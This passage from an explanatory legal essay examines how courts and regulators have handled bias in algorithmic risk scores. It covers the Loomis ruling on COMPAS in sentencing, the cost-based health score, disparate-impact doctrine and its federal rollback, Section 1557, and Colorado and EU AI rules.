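The court responded to Loomis's complaint about secrecy by saying that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistakes. This answers only part of his complaint, because a defendant who can see the answers but not their weights can find a mistake but can't show that it changed the score. Glenn Rodríguez had this problem after the parole board turned him down.

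The court's reasoning about sex is weaker. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex because the method was secret. The State said the corrections department ranked each person against others of the same sex. The court accepted that using sex makes the score more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. But ranking women only against women does not correct for that difference, because it gives the riskiest tenth of women the same score as the riskiest tenth of men, even though the women are less likely to reoffend. In Broward County, women had fewer new arrests than men with the same score. This probably did not hurt Loomis, because a man will usually rank lower among men than in a mixed group.

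The court agreed that a sentence based mainly on group data could violate due process, so it limited how judges may use the score. A judge may use it to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. These limits are hard to apply because someone the judge considers too dangerous to supervise in the community will usually go to prison.

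Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as higher risk.
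- The score compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders reflects ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks earlier. The court cited the analysis and Northpointe's objection to it, but declined to judge the reliability of any study.

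Warnings are easy to add and give judges more information, but these warnings don't specify how much to discount a score. A judge who reads the one about minority offenders might treat a Black defendant's high score as exaggerated. The Broward data give no reason to do that, at least for predictions of arrest. Telling judges how often a high score turns out to be right, as Pollanen recommends, would be more useful.

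Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. This makes the ruling hard for later defendants to use, since a judge can nearly always cite the crime and the defendant's record as independent reasons for the sentence.

No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction the main opinion had blurred. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe.

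Equivant, the company that develops COMPAS, said in its statement *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. That refusal set no precedent, so the constitutional question is still open outside Wisconsin.

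### Access to the score

Defendants have had more success when they asked only to see their own assessment. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man on probation had a right to see his full assessment on the LSI-R, a rival to COMPAS, after a judge used it to set the conditions of his probation. This gave him roughly the same access as Loomis, who could see the answers in his assessment but could not test the formula.

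Idaho's legislature went further in 2019. It required the builders of pretrial risk tools to open the tools' data and records to public inspection, and barred them from citing trade secrecy to withhold information from a defendant. The law directly addresses Loomis's first complaint.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal doubts that governments will do enough and also proposes codes of conduct, impact statements and legal protection for whistleblowers. A whistleblower could have told outsiders how COMPAS weighs its inputs. But nobody needed inside information to see that the health score predicted cost, and its developers do not seem to have realised how that affected Black patients.

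### Proving discrimination

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers only the first. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect does not by itself make an official act unconstitutional. A plaintiff must prove a discriminatory purpose. The Court later said that such a purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

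Discriminatory intent is very hard to prove against a score that leaves out race. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan knew that some inputs could correlate with race, but he defended them on grounds of accuracy, a reason unrelated to any wish to harm people.

Courts seldom accept statistics alone as proof of discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a study that found large racial disparities in the state's death sentences. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld his sentence because he had not shown that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. A defendant who relied on the COMPAS error rates that ProPublica reported would probably lose for the same reason.

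A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. Where the law allows one, it usually has three steps, which courts developed mainly in employment cases:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate and important need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less harm.

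The health score would be a good candidate for a disparate-impact claim, but the plaintiff would have to compare equally ill patients, because selection rates alone show no harm. The hospital could then say that it needed to control costs. The plaintiff could reply that a model trained to predict chronic conditions captures almost as much avoidable cost and selects far more Black patients.

The disparity in COMPAS is easy to show because the score flags far more Black defendants than white ones as high risk, but a less harmful alternative is hard to find. Simple models using age and prior offences are about as unequal, and equalising error rates would mean that a flag corresponds to a different likelihood of reoffending for each group.

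### Why separate thresholds are risky

If a county set a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones to equalise false positive rates, it would be using race intentionally, so a white defendant whose score fell between the two thresholds could sue. A court would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. The county would have to show that separate thresholds were the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling public interest.

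A risk score that used race to equalize error rates would probably not survive a constitutional challenge. In its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, the Supreme Court called strict scrutiny, the test for government use of race, "daunting" and said that equal protection cannot mean different things for people of different races. Roggensack's opinion in Loomis also says that defendants have a due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of race. The law therefore makes it hard to challenge unequal error rates and also hard to correct them directly by using race.

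Changing the label is probably much safer. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost applies one rule to everyone and needs data on race only to check the results. Someone might still object that the hospital chose the new label to help Black patients, but the hospital could answer that the programme was always meant for sick people.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

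Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most hospitals and many courts and police departments. The Supreme Court has held that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal agencies also had regulations under Title VI that banned methods with a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private individuals could not sue under these regulations, so only the agencies could enforce them.

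On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can direct agencies to change their regulations.

On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) deleted its 1966 ban on "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. It also said it would no longer pursue disparate-impact cases under Title VI against the organisations it funds. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a matching rule in June 2026, and the Department of Education (2026) did the same in July.

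The most important change for the health score came on 23 July 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI rules. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, concludes that people with claims of unintended racial discrimination now effectively have no recourse under Title VI. Some other statutes still recognise disparate impact, including the Fair Housing Act, but that law does not cover sentencing or the selection of patients.

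The Justice Department's main legal argument is that an agency cannot ban conduct that the statute permits. This argument is serious because the Supreme Court only assumed in *Sandoval* that the regulations were valid, and noted that they were in "considerable tension" with its earlier rulings. The department also argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to treat people differently by race so that their numbers look balanced, and makes them pay for studies to find disparities they did not know about.

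The National Health Law Program opposes the rescission in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*. It argues that the rescinded regulations let communities challenge unequal access to care, harmful delays and financial burdens without having to prove intent.

The worry about racial balancing is partly justified for COMPAS, since a county under pressure to equalise error rates might well set a separate threshold for each race. It is much weaker for the health score, because changing the outcome the score predicts does not require sorting patients by race. The burden of looking for unknown disparities is also a poor objection in that case, because neither the hospital nor the manufacturer seems to have known about the problem until outside researchers looked.

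### The health score and Section 1557

Within days of the health study's publication in October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, asking it to investigate and to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to two federal agencies and five large health insurers to ask what they were doing about bias in such algorithms.

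The most lasting response is a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the section of the 2010 health reform law that bans discrimination in health programmes with federal funding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) sets out three requirements for "patient care decision support tools":

- A hospital, insurer or other covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
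- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those traits.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts and neural networks.

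*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a January letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, explained what reasonable efforts might include. A hospital could ask vendors what inputs their tools use, read published research, audit how a tool performs in practice, or let staff override the tool's results. The office would expect more of a large hospital with its own IT department than of a small practice. The letter's main example was a formula for kidney function that gave different results for Black patients, which led to fewer referrals to specialists. Hospitals could simply switch to a version that does not use race.

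The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* welcomed the rule but said that the duties to identify tools and reduce risks should apply to every tool, because bias can arise whatever the inputs are. The health score, for example, was biased even though its developers left out race. One practical argument for the narrower rule is that a small clinic can ask a vendor for a list of inputs but may not have enough patients to test whether a score underrates one group.

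The narrower duties may still happen to cover the health score because its inputs include age and sex. A hospital would have to identify the score and then make efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use, and the rule does not limit those efforts to age and sex discrimination. In practice, a hospital might not look for racial bias. The letter said that using age is more likely than using race to serve a sound clinical purpose and might not need extensive precautions.

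The rule is still in force, except for parts concerning gender identity that a federal court in Mississippi struck down in October 2025. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in effect. According to LeadingAge, the changes HHS made in July affected only Title VI.

The rule's effect on unintended racial bias is much less certain. Its provision on decision tools does not say whether "discriminate" includes unintended effects. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI, which HHS now applies only to intentional discrimination. The department therefore seems unlikely to act against a hospital just for using a score that predicts cost, even if Black patients have to be sicker to qualify for extra care.

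### States and Europe

In 2024, Colorado passed the best-known state law on algorithmic discrimination. As passed, it required developers of high-risk AI systems and organizations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended disparate effects, in important decisions about jobs, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Organizations using the systems also had to assess their effects and tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision. The law did not list sentencing or bail among the decisions it covered, so it was not aimed at scores like COMPAS.

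The argument for such a law is that it makes companies look for bias before anyone is harmed. Businesses objected to the cost and to the uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care, and in 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. In December 2025 another executive order criticised the Colorado law by name, saying that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid affecting groups differently. The opposite happened with the health score, since changing its label made it more accurate about illness.

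European law has long offered more protection against unintended discrimination. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020), both the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law prohibit "indirect discrimination", which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. The organisation can defend the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

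He thinks these laws prohibit many kinds of algorithmic discrimination but are hard to enforce. A woman who is refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see whether the bank refuses women more often than men. The test of proportionality is also vague, so organisations may not know in advance whether a system is legal. A patient with a low health score would find discrimination even harder to detect than the loan applicant would, since the patient might not know that the score or the programme existed.

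The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts more of the burden on those who build and use the systems. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that help a human assess someone using objective facts linked to a crime. A court that used COMPAS alongside a defendant's record would therefore probably avoid the ban, although its questions about attitudes would invite a challenge.

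The Act classes most other police tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Under strict conditions, they may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. This removes an obstacle to audits like the one that found racial bias in the health score. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

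A general law like this covers new uses before a scandal occurs in each field, but its definitions may not suit every tool. A weighted sum like the COMPAS formula may not count as AI under the Act, whereas the American health rule covers any decision tool, however simple. Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers separate rules for each sector, because what is fair and what can go wrong differ between sectors. The two American scores support his view, since a high score harms a defendant but helps a patient.
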